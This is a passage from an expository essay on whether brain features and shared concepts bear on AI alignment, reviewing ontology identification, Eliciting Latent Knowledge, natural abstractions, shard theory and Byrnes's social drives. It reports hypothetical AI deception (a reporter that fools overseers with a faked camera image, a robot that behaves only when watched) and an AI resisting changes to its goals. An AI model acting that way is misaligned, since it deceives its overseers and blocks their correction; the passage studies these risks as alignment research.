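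Finally, a feature can change what the system finds rewarding. If one animal finds salty water rewarding only when it is short of salt, and another always finds it rewarding, they will come to seek different things even if they learn in exactly the same way.

On current evidence, a rough classification looks like this:

| | Cost and speed | What the system learns | What it finds rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
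| Dendrites | yes | perhaps | probably not |
| Astrocytes | probably | perhaps | perhaps |
| Neuromodulators | yes | yes | they carry the signal but don't set its source |
| Learning rules | yes | yes, at least from limited experience | not directly |

Judging by Wu and colleagues' networks, dendrites mainly save resources. But real dendrites are more complicated than the simulated branches and could make some functions easier to learn than others.

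Astrocytes are the hardest to classify. In zebrafish, they keep a tally of failed swims, which looks like a form of slow memory that takes few resources. Changing the tally also changes how long the fish persists, and persistence is part of what people mean by motivation. No one has shown that changing the tally affects what the fish finds rewarding.

Neuromodulators change a circuit's gain, which learned gates can imitate, and act as teaching signals that affect what an animal learns. But circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, not dopamine, make sugar rewarding. A programmer doesn't need dopamine to write a reward that shrinks as a need is met, and a machine that did use dopamine would pursue whatever its builders had connected to the release. The difference in reward therefore belongs at Marr's top level, which describes what a system computes and why. This supports the view that cells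 are a detail, but it doesn't make today's AIs more like people, because their developers haven't given them the rewards that the hypothalamus provides.

Learning rules most clearly affect what a system learns from a few examples, as when the hippocampus learns from a single event. Chirimuuta notes that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals, which she attributes partly to chemical processes that the models omit. With enough experience, the rule may matter less. If a hard task has only one good solution, as the contravariance principle implies, different rules should arrive at it. But Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions differed even between networks trained with the same rule, so learners can differ a lot without losing accuracy.

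### A test with brainlike feedback

Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, tested a feature that comes from the physiology of dendrites. The feedback that reaches the apical dendrite mostly changes the strength of a neuron's response without starting one. The researchers imitated this by multiplying each unit's ordinary input by

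m = 1 + σ(feedback)

where σ replaces negative totals with zero. An input of 0.4 with feedback of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. An input of 0 stays at 0 however strong the feedback is.

Each network had four visual regions and three auditory ones. In the brainlike version, the visual regions sent ordinary input to the auditory regions and received feedback from them. The researchers inferred this arrangement from the layers of human cortex. A reversed version swapped the two directions, and three others set them at random. All the networks learned by backpropagation from the same examples, with ten random starts for each version. Their task was to identify a picture paired with a sound, which was helpful when the picture was ambiguous and misleading when it was clear.

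Tugsbayar and colleagues then tested a case absent from training, an ambiguous picture with a mismatched sound. The brainlike networks relied on the picture from the start, while the others came to do so only later in training. People also tend to favour vision. All versions learned equally well from pictures alone, so the brainlike networks' early reliance on the picture didn't come from better vision. When the task was to name ambiguous sounds, only the brainlike version and one of the random versions learned to use a helpful picture.

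The comparisons so far vary the direction of the feedback, not whether a network has it. To test whether having it matters, the researchers built a control with the same connections, all of them ordinary. They compared it with a brainlike version in which feedback could also drive units weakly, as it sometimes does in the brain. The two were about equally accurate, but the brainlike network consistently favoured vision, while the control's preference was weaker and varied more with the task and the random start.

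The networks also differed internally. When sounds were irrelevant to naming a picture, the later auditory regions of the control network still sorted them into clear groups, while those of the brainlike network mostly didn't.

This is fairly good evidence that a cellular feature can change what a network learns from the same experience, even when accuracy hardly changes. eLife rated the evidence in Tugsbayar and colleagues' paper as solid, but considered the case for a general framework that predicts behaviour only partly supported. The networks were small, with about 280,000 parameters, and the sounds were easier to learn than the pictures, which affected some of the preferences. The researchers didn't compare the networks with brain recordings.

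The result is mixed evidence in the dispute between the two positions. Leaving out the feedback made a difference, as Brette and Chirimuuta would expect. But the feedback ran as ordinary software, so adding it required no living cells. A preference for pictures over sounds is also a much smaller difference than a different concept or motive. The labels fixed the categories in advance, and every network had the same objective.

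### What would show an effect on concepts or motives

To test whether a cellular feature changes a network's concepts, researchers could train two groups of networks on the same unlabelled material, one with the feature and the other with enough extra ordinary units to match it in size and accuracy. They would then ask both groups about cases the material leaves open, such as whether a lie that nobody ever discovers harms the person who believed it. To count as an effect of the feature, the differences between the groups would have to be larger than those that random starting weights produce within each group. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with more data and larger networks. If the gap then closed, the feature would probably have affected only how fast the networks learned, but if it stayed open, the feature would have changed the concept.

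Testing for a change in motives requires a different experiment, in which two possible goals coincide during training and are separated afterward. Suppose simulated animals get a reward for eating fruit that always lies beside a lamp, and researchers later move the lamp away. If most animals with the cellular feature go to the fruit and most without it go to the lamp, the feature has changed what they learned to pursue, although the reward was the same.

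It would help to run this experiment with two reward functions, one fixed and one that depends on hunger, giving four groups. The cellular feature would be a detail if behaviour depended only on the reward function, but not if animals with the same reward function still behaved differently depending on the feature.

Chirimuuta could object that any simulated feature leaves out the chemistry that matters, but experiments on living animals would avoid this problem. Researchers could block the astrocytes' noradrenaline receptors while a mouse learns, let the receptors recover, and then test the mouse on choices that its training left open. If it still chose differently from untreated mice, the astrocytes would have affected what it learned, and not just how its brain worked during training.

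## Arguments from shared concepts

Almost everything people want from an AI involves concepts. "Don't hurt anyone" is about people and harm, not camera pixels or the positions of atoms. If an AI divides the world into roughly the categories people use, its developers can state a goal in those categories and expect the AI to interpret it as they meant it. They could also look for the AI's representation of harm and check whether it becomes active while the AI plans. Both would be much harder if the AI's categories were very different from people's.

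### Finding a human concept in an AI's model of the world

In alignment research, ontology identification is the problem of matching human concepts to an AI's model of the world. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose this goal because diamond is easy to define as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms.

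The article *Ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. Their AI can only consider universes built from indivisible atoms, and its goal counts carbon atoms with the right bonds. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, a sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom consists of a nucleus with six protons and the surrounding electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. This AI's goal includes no rule for doing that. The AI instead acts on the remote possibility that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where a giant computer is faking the evidence for nuclei.

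Translating an old concept into new terms can also require a moral decision. Once people think of a mind as a collection of abilities, they have to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has some of those abilities and lacks others, counts as a person.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a closely related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer from their senses, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the sensations. For example, they want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy. But "happy stranger" is a concept in a human's model of the world, so an AI has to work out what that concept refers to in the real world. Some concepts refer to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy.

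An AI could try to avoid the problem by showing people pictures of possible worlds and learning which worlds they prefer. People would rank a world low if its pictures showed mass graves. But they wouldn't notice a genocide that the pictures left out, so the AI might learn that people find genocide more acceptable when it is unreported.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show that this can happen even when the AI's model contains the truth. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses plans by predicting what a camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the AI's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the answer in the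 AI's model and puts it into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays (in training) | diamond | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft (in training) | empty stand | no | no |
| Theft behind a faked picture (not in training) | diamond | no | yes |

If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator even fits better, because it copies their mistakes.

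Shared concepts would help a complexity penalty select the right reporter. Christiano and colleagues propose this penalty as one idea, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the AI already represents where the diamond is, the direct translator only has to look that up, so it should be the simpler reporter. If the AI represents only particles and fields, the translation could be longer than the model of a human, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which people would not recognize the AI's internal categories as abstractions at all.

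The similarity premise is that the AI's representations of the things people value overlap with people's own. This is a claim about Marr's middle level, so the AI's units don't have to resemble brain cells. Dendrites, astrocytes and neuromodulators could undermine the premise only by changing which categories a brain learns. Tugsbayar and colleagues' experiment with brainlike feedback couldn't test whether they do, because its labels fixed the categories.

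### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, gave a reason to expect the overlap. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, you need only the gear's angle. In a sealed box of gas, chaos soon erases almost all information about where each molecule started. What lasts is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth's proposal is that concepts are summaries of this kind, which keep the information that matters far away and drop the rest. If X and Y are distant parts of the world and S is the summary, then

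P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) × P(Y | S)

Once you know S, further details of X don't help you predict Y. Suppose a distant gauge has a 90% chance of reading high, given the energy, volume and number of molecules in the box. Also knowing where every molecule was an hour ago would not change that probability.

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims: that most physical systems have such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical questions and hopes theorems will settle much of the third. If all three hold, an AI should learn concepts like "tree" and "person" whether it runs on neurons or chips.

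The hypothesis resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis but is more specific about which representations will recur. It also covers only the things that values are about, not the values themselves, so an AI could have the human concept of a person without wanting any person to be well.

One good objection in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists took the island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators and anthropologists had the same kind of brain and thought about the same ocean, but their different tasks and tools had given them concepts that each group struggled to explain to the other.

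Wentworth replied to a similar objection that minds need not use all the natural concepts. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that natural concepts are spaced apart, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This spacing would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. But shared human biases would explain it equally well, and an AI might not have those biases.

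The theory remains unfinished. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review that also formally proved some of Wentworth's results, criticized the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), the theory still lacks a good range of worked examples, and the link between the mathematics and actual concepts is not rigorous enough.

### From trees to honesty

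The best evidence that brains and networks converge comes from studies of object images and sentence processing. Extending it to concepts like honesty or harm would be a large step. Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a concept will be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly meets this condition, but human ideas of justice probably also depend on innate social instincts, which are complicated and evolved through a long and partly accidental history. A critic in the discussion of *The Plan 2025 Update*, a later report on Wentworth's research, makes the same point about love and humour.

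On this view, the most important differences are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the dendrites. A network could match the cortex closely and still lack whatever makes unfairness feel bad.

The same commenter also gave the best reason for hope, which is that a concept becomes useful for predicting the world if enough influential agents use it, however odd its origin. Ideas of fairness affect court rulings, strikes and family arguments, so a system that predicts human writing has to represent fairness in some form, even if it lacks the human instincts behind the concept.

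Such a system would learn the concept the way an anthropologist learns what counts as an insult in a foreign village. That may be enough for following instructions in familiar situations. It is less reassuring for cases nobody has written about, where people would consult their own reactions.

### An experiment with moral actions

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether humanlike representations help a system learn what people consider right. In each round, a simple learning program chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 50 and received a reward close to the action's moral score. Its representation of the actions was a table of how similar each pair was.

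The table lets the program estimate the value of an action it has never tried. Suppose it has received 10 for stealing a coin and 80 for honoring a customer's reservation, and must now estimate the value of refusing to pay a taxi driver. In the simplest version, it averages the earlier rewards, weighted by similarity. If refusing to pay has a similarity of 90 to the theft and 10 to honoring the reservation, the estimate is (90 × 10 + 10 × 80)/100 = 17. If the similarities are 40 and 60, the estimate is 52, and the program may well try refusing to pay.

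Wynn and colleagues invented moral scores between −3 and 3 for a set of actions and made a table of similarities, where the similarity of two actions was 6 minus the difference between their scores. They then corrupted the table by varying amounts in more than 2,300 runs. The program took fewer immoral actions when the table was closer to the original, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.80 for three kinds of learner. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the original table was calculated from the moral scores. A more useful finding is that the program did worse with a sufficiently corrupted table than with no table.

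The second experiment was a fairer test, using real descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, or no longer bringing wine to a friend's game nights because he is a recovering alcoholic. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and another 200 rated how similar the actions were, without being told to consider morality. The researchers compared these similarity ratings with similarities from 16 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and from three GPT models that they asked directly.

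No model came very close to the human similarities. GPT-4 had the highest correlation with them, at 0.396, and the lowest was 0.063. When the program used the embedding models' tables, more humanlike tables correlated with higher rewards (0.24) and fewer immoral actions (−0.31). The human table gave the best results on every measure. When the researchers gradually corrupted the human data, these correlations were far stronger, at about 0.89 and −0.89.

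The figures for actual models are weaker. A rank correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks, so most of the difference between models came from something else. GPT-3.5 is a clear exception to the pattern. Its similarities correlated with people's at only 0.147, but the program did well with them.

Wynn and colleagues call representational similarity "helpful (although not sufficient)", which seems right. They tested only judgments about justice, using ratings from English speakers in the United States, and their language models are now several generations old. The program also received people's moral ratings as its reward, so the experiment measured how quickly a system can learn what people approve of, not whether it would keep doing what they approve of if the reward changed.

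### Making an AI's concepts more human

If more humanlike representations help, developers could try to produce them deliberately. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025. They used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Standard models were often good at this when the other two pictures belonged to one narrow category, but poor at broader groupings. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

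To correct this, the researchers took a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation to its representations so that its choices matched people's. They used this "teacher" to label a great many new sets of three pictures, and then trained other models on the labels. A new test with 473 participants gave these results:

| Kind of comparison | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
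| Across broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category's boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Random choices would score 33%. The models could beat the human score because the test counts the majority's choice as correct, and individual people often disagree with the majority. The retrained models were also uncertain about the same pictures as people, and they were up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on photographs that AI models usually misclassify.

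This is mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. "Animal" should be as natural a category as any, but ordinary training left it poorly organized in most of the models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025 trained on text as well as images, did at most slightly better than the best standard vision model. But a linear transformation was enough to make the teacher nearly as good as the human data allowed, so the information must already have been in its representations, with too little weight. This is encouraging for alignment, since developers can find and strengthen a concept more easily than they can add one.

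Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context, a limitation that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses. They also note that concepts vary between people and cultures, and that human judgments contain errors that a machine should perhaps not copy.

Another source of human concepts is the brain itself. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap that Patrick Mineault co-wrote, reviews several ways to use neuroscience for safety, including training AI further on brain recordings and building systems that imitate the brain's representations or architecture. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay on the roadmap in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, suggests that AI might become harder to fool with altered images, better at doing what people mean instead of what they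 literally say, and easier to inspect.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post had already suggested training an AI on its usual task while also requiring that a program trained to recognize concepts in human brain activity could recognize them in the AI. The commenter cited a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues in which people read words for tools and dwellings or saw drawings of them. For 8 of the 12 participants, a program trained on the other 11 people's brain responses to the words could reliably tell whether the participant was seeing a drawing of a tool or a dwelling.

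Tools and dwellings are very different concepts from honesty, though, and brain recordings are very noisy. Muttenthaler and colleagues got their improvement from people's choices alone, which are much cheaper to collect. Recordings would be worth the trouble if they captured something about a concept that people can't report, but this hasn't been shown yet. According to the essay in The Transmitter, not everything about humans is safe, and neuroscientists understand little about some of the most relevant abilities, such as balancing competing rewards or imagining what others are thinking.

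Some researchers doubt that AI should become more brainlike. Cheung, who co-wrote the paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026) that copying human representations would limit an AI to human ability. His example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. A human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, and it helped AlphaGo win. Cheung still considers similarity to the brain a proper aim for models meant to explain the brain. He would judge other AI by the outcomes people care about, such as cures and discoveries, however alien its features are.

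This works well for Go because the rules define a win and anyone can check it. The diamond in the vault is harder because the outcome looks good to people but is actually bad. Telling the difference requires a question in human terms that can be answered from the AI's model. Cheung's argument doesn't remove that need, but it suggests a compromise in which an AI could use alien representations for most of its work as long as it also represented the things people care about in a form people could find.

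### Understanding a concept without being moved by it

The main objection to the argument from shared concepts is that an AI can understand a human concept without being motivated to act on it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty very well. Likewise, the human simulator in the vault can deceive people only because it models their beliefs so well. A better understanding of human concepts could therefore make a badly motivated AI more dangerous.

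If AIs share human concepts, ordinary training on human feedback might be enough to make them pursue what people want. Wentworth calls this outcome "alignment by default". According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *The Plan 2025 Update*, he gave it about a 10% chance of working, even though he expected the natural abstraction part to hold.

The best reply is that the AI only needs to have the concept, because developers can then connect it to whatever motivates the AI. Wentworth proposes learning to read an AI's concepts, choosing a suitable one, and redirecting the AI's planning towards it, which he calls retargeting the search. A supporter in the same discussion points out that people can plan for goals they don't have. An honest person asked how to rob a bank can produce a plan about as good as the ones they make for themselves. Any general problem-solver also has to keep applying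 the same abilities to new subproblems. Planning may therefore be separate enough from goals for developers to swap one goal for another.

A critic replied that values are probably spread messily through a mind, with no clear boundary between wanting and understanding. People can easily imagine having a different goal for a few minutes, but nobody knows what change to a brain would make a person pursue an assigned goal for fifty years. The person might also notice the change and try to reverse it. After more thought, the critic became slightly more hopeful about retargeting a mind towards well-defined research problems, but not towards human values in general.

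Retargeting also requires somebody to choose the concept. "Diamond" would be a fairly safe target, but an AI may not form the concept of "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer" on its own. How people would extend their values to new cases, such as the chimpanzee, may depend on the drives and social instincts they were born with. An AI without those could still predict what people would decide, but its developers would have to make sure it was predicting an informed decision, not just what people would say after looking at the camera.

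## Arguments from how people acquire values

Newborn babies don't care about honesty, but most come to care about it at least somewhat by adulthood. Human development is the only process known to give a general intelligence human values, so some alignment researchers study it for clues about how to train AI. They disagree about how much of the result comes from general learning, which AIs also do, and how much from innate drives that AIs lack.

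### Shard theory

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, the idea that people acquire their values during their lifetimes through general learning and fairly simple rewards. A shard is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as its example.

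Suppose a girl is drawing next to a classmate when she thinks of a joke. She tells it, he smiles, and seeing the smile activates her brain's reward system. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, a process called credit assignment. Say, using invented numbers, that in his company the thought of joking has a strength of 1 and the thought of drawing has a strength of 3, and that she acts on each in proportion to its strength. She jokes 25% of the time. If each smile adds 2 to the strength of joking, she jokes 50% of the time after one smile and about 63% after two. Her behaviour alone at home doesn't change, because the smiles strengthened a thought that arises in his company.

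As she gets better at predicting events, the shard also starts to influence longer plans, such as inviting him over on Saturday. Other shards, perhaps one that formed around sweet drinks, push her towards other plans, and she follows the plan that her shards together support most strongly.

By this stage the girl wants to see her friend, and she may never have heard of her reward system. Pope made a similar point about language models on the podcast AXRP in 2023. Training made GPT-4 better at predicting text, but any goals GPT-4 has are not about reducing its prediction errors. If learning generally works this way, an AI rewarded for helping people might come to care about helping them, and not about the rewards.

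Pope bases the comparison on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the genome sets up the cortex much as programmers set a network's initial weights, specifying little about behaviour, though it specifies some circuits directly. The second is that most human ability comes from predicting sensory input, as most of a language model's ability comes from predicting text. The third is that a small amount of reinforcement learning directs this ability towards useful ends. Pope sees one clear difference, which is that people receive rewards throughout childhood, whereas developers usually add reinforcement learning after pretraining. He thought a method for using human preferences during pretraining had narrowed that gap.

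Pope concludes that the best way to give an AI human values is to copy the process that produces them in people, because nobody can list everything those values contain. He compares the task to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a human copyist can, but the copyist may reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Daniel Filan, the host, objects that a good camera is much easier to get than a good painter. Pope replies that the comparison fails on this point, since deep learning is so far the only method that produces capable systems.

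The argument is good if AI training copies the parts of human development that matter for acquiring values. If human values depend on particular innate rewards, training that copies the general learning method but not those rewards could leave out values that nobody thought to list.

Shard theory may also tie values too closely to the situations in which they formed. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context fits conditioning but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who decides that eating meat is wrong may stop eating it at home, at work and on holiday all at once, without first being rewarded for avoiding it in each place.

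### Drives that respond to thoughts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch. But he puts much more emphasis on the steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the cortex with its rewards.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls the difficulty this division creates the symbol grounding problem. In Asterisk's example, a person feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The steering system supposedly generates the unpleasant signal, but evolution couldn't have given that system the concept "scientist", which each person learns separately and stores in a different pattern of neurons.

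Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which use activity in the learning system to predict what the steering system is about to do. According to his theory, for example, a baby laughs when an innate circuit detects slight signs of danger, such as tickling, in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before the laugh. Years later, a joke about an awkward dinner can produce one of those patterns, and the person laughs even though nobody is tickling them.

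The assessors also let people get rewards just from thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain why this is useful. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one behind the sofa. If the unpleasant signal came only from the detector, a frightened person could close their eyes, feel better, and learn that this solves the problem. An assessor that responds to the belief that a spider is nearby keeps the signal going after the person's eyes are closed.

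Byrnes proposes that a single "compassion / spite circuit" applies the same trick to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whom that person is thinking about:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good to me | Approval Reward: their good opinion of me feels good |
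| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good to me | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains the top row using the example of a man called Ahmed. Compassion means wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked means wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about you. One circuit could produce both, because its strongest activations often occur when Ahmed is thinking about you, such as when he turns and makes eye contact.

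Sympathy Reward is the simpler of the two. Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025), would explain much more of social life, including why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. On this account, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because approval is more rewarding when it comes from somebody they admire. People also get a weaker version of the reward, perhaps 10,000 times a day, when they imagine how they look to others, and Byrnes thinks this is what pride is. Somebody saving for three months to buy a car is therefore rewarded at each deposit, because it feels like something their friends would admire.

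### The robot and the reward button

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that programmers couldn't get the same result by rewarding good behaviour. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want somebody to notice it following them, and would be willing to deceive people to get that, but it would not come to take pride in following them.

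Suppose the robot saves effort worth 0.5 by breaking a rule and receives a penalty of 1 if it is caught. It loses 0.5 overall if somebody sees and gains 0.5 if nobody does, so it learns to check whether anyone is watching. Now suppose that just thinking about its owner's disappointment carries a penalty of 0.8. Breaking the rule in private then yields 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the robot has a reason to behave when it is alone.

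Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends on what a system does and not on what it thinks. Nearly all reward functions in the reinforcement learning literature are behaviorist. The human reward function depends partly on the person's thoughts, and this also affects what people want to want. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away, because people they respect would admire them for quitting. An AI without Approval Reward would have no such conflict. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would want to keep wanting that until it succeeded, and would resist attempts to change its mind.

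Byrnes reaches different verdicts on different kinds of AI. Language models imitate people, who have Approval Reward, so the models behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists say this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful, but optimists doubt this. Byrnes says "Beats me" about who is right, and adds that he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) anyway.

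He has no such doubts about reinforcement-learning agents. They will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody knows how to do that. *Foom & Doom 2* makes the stronger prediction that, without a conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die.

Most of today's AI assistants fall between these two cases, because pretraining teaches them to imitate people and post-training then uses rewards that are mostly behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. His argument gives a reason to expect that the more post-training shapes a model, the less safe it is to assume the model will behave like a person, but it sets no threshold for how much reinforcement learning would be too much.

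### Would kindness survive without its own reward?

The two accounts disagree mainly about whether general learning would make people care about each other without a dedicated reward for it. *Against empathy-by-default* describes the argument that it would. Brains tend to attach similar feelings to similar situations, and "my friend is happy" resembles "I am happy", so a child who finds her own happiness motivating should find her friend's happiness somewhat motivating too.

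Byrnes objects that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that have something in common. In *Social drives 1* he adds that a desire lasts only if it continues to predict reward. The rule for correcting a prediction by half of each error shows what he means. Suppose a girl enjoys juice, and the feeling spills over so that she expects a reward of 0.6 when her friend gets some:

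| Times she has seen her friend drink juice | Expected reward if none follows | Expected reward if an innate drive supplies 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

With no reward of its own, the borrowed feeling soon disappears. With a small innate reward, it settles at about 0.4 and stays there.

A defender of shard theory could reply that friends return favours, so the girl's kindness keeps producing ordinary rewards. That would not explain kindness towards those who can't repay it, such as strangers, animals or anyone much weaker, which is the kind people would need from a very powerful AI. A defender could also reply that people protect the values they already have. A girl who cares about her friend may try to keep caring about him, for instance by avoiding people who mock him. Adults seem to do this, but the girl's concern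 would have to last long enough for her to notice it and want to keep it.

Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree less than it seems, because the shard theorists' own example begins with a smile that activates the girl's reward system. A liking for smiles is already an innate social drive, or something learned from one. Pope writes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that "human value formation is not that complex", which is compatible with a few simple drives like this. Byrnes adds that the drive has to respond to beliefs about other people's feelings. A reward for seeing smiles would by itself teach a child to make people smile, for instance by telling pleasant lies, but it would give her no reason to worry about an unhappy friend in another town.

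In both accounts, social approval also plays a large part in which desires people endorse. Pope told Filan that people want to keep being good but wouldn't mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, and he attributed the difference partly to feedback from others. He didn't explain why that feedback is so motivating, and Approval Reward is one explanation.

### Evidence from psychopathy, genes and childhood

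Psychopaths seem to be the most direct evidence for specialised drives. They feel little guilt or concern for others, yet their general learning appears to work, since they can learn language, make plans and predict other people well enough to manipulate them. In a review of the biology of selfish and selfless behaviour, Sonne and Gash (2018) report that emotional processing is profoundly muted in psychopaths and significantly enhanced in unusually altruistic people.

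Byrnes explains this with an untested theory that he describes as simple and says he likes. In his account, the compassion / spite circuit multiplies its output by arousal, the brief burst of bodily alertness that people feel when something important happens. People with constitutionally low arousal would therefore have weak Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but normal hunger, which arousal doesn't multiply. He thinks this also explains why the psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals for pity as a sign of sociopathy. Somebody without Approval Reward would find such appeals useful and wouldn't find them unpleasant to make.

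Even if Byrnes is right about arousal, psychopathy shows only that rewards matter. Shard theory also implies that a child who gets little reward from a friend's smile will form a weaker friendship shard. The evidence would favour Byrnes only if it showed that a specific social circuit was missing, and general low arousal is almost the opposite.

The theory is hard to test at present, as an exchange in the comments on *Social drives 2* shows. A commenter reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others while being extremely sensitive to their opinions. This combination is odd if the same circuit produces both rewards. Byrnes suggested that the person might have the missing feelings without noticing them, or might have learned early on to avoid feelings that were too painful. The commenter found some of this plausible. But until somebody can measure the circuit, the theory doesn't predict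 very much, because it can fit both people who lack both rewards and people who seem to lack only one.

Genetic evidence has a similar limit. Byrnes usually attributes personality differences between adults of the same culture to innate drives of different strengths, mainly because twin and family studies find that personality is substantially heritable. He suggests that people try many ways of behaving and keep whatever feels innately appealing. Introverts go to parties, for example, and kind people are sometimes mean. The heritability evidence weakens any theory in which upbringing alone makes people kind, but it can't show how many drives there are or what they detect. It also doesn't measure the effect of things that nearly every child in a culture receives, such as being told not to hit people. Sonne and Gash conclude that therapy and cultural experience can move people along the range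 from selfish to selfless.

Some work on infants suggests that they can learn a lot from simple innate signals. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which a simulated infant starts with a detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the detector teaches the system to recognize hands. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the system can then use hands and an innate face detector to learn to tell where someone is looking. Pope would expect complicated abilities to develop this way, from a small amount of innate information. The result comes from a computer model, though, and following someone's gaze is very different from caring about them.

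The wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes that Byrnes mentions elsewhere suggest that human kindness requires more than a loving home. But these animals differ from children in their learning systems as well as their drives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

Some researchers who study norms offer a third possibility, that people have a dedicated psychological system for detecting local rules, obeying them and punishing those who break them (*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Emotion Researcher). Such a system would be more innate machinery than Byrnes proposes. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues instead that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread this way. This account fits Approval Reward well, but it also fits shard theory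 with a few social rewards.

Punishment is a difficult case for Approval Reward. Another commenter pointed out that Approval Reward can explain why people punish dishonesty if others already admire them for it, but not how the practice started. Byrnes begins his answer with two sisters, one who wants pizza and one who wants sushi. Each makes the other's evening worse, so each feels some anger. Everyone learns from such scenes that being angry at somebody's behaviour means disliking it. A person can then impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. The explanation is reasonable, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out the mechanism that turns a friend into an enemy at the first step.

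### How much of Byrnes's circuit is known?

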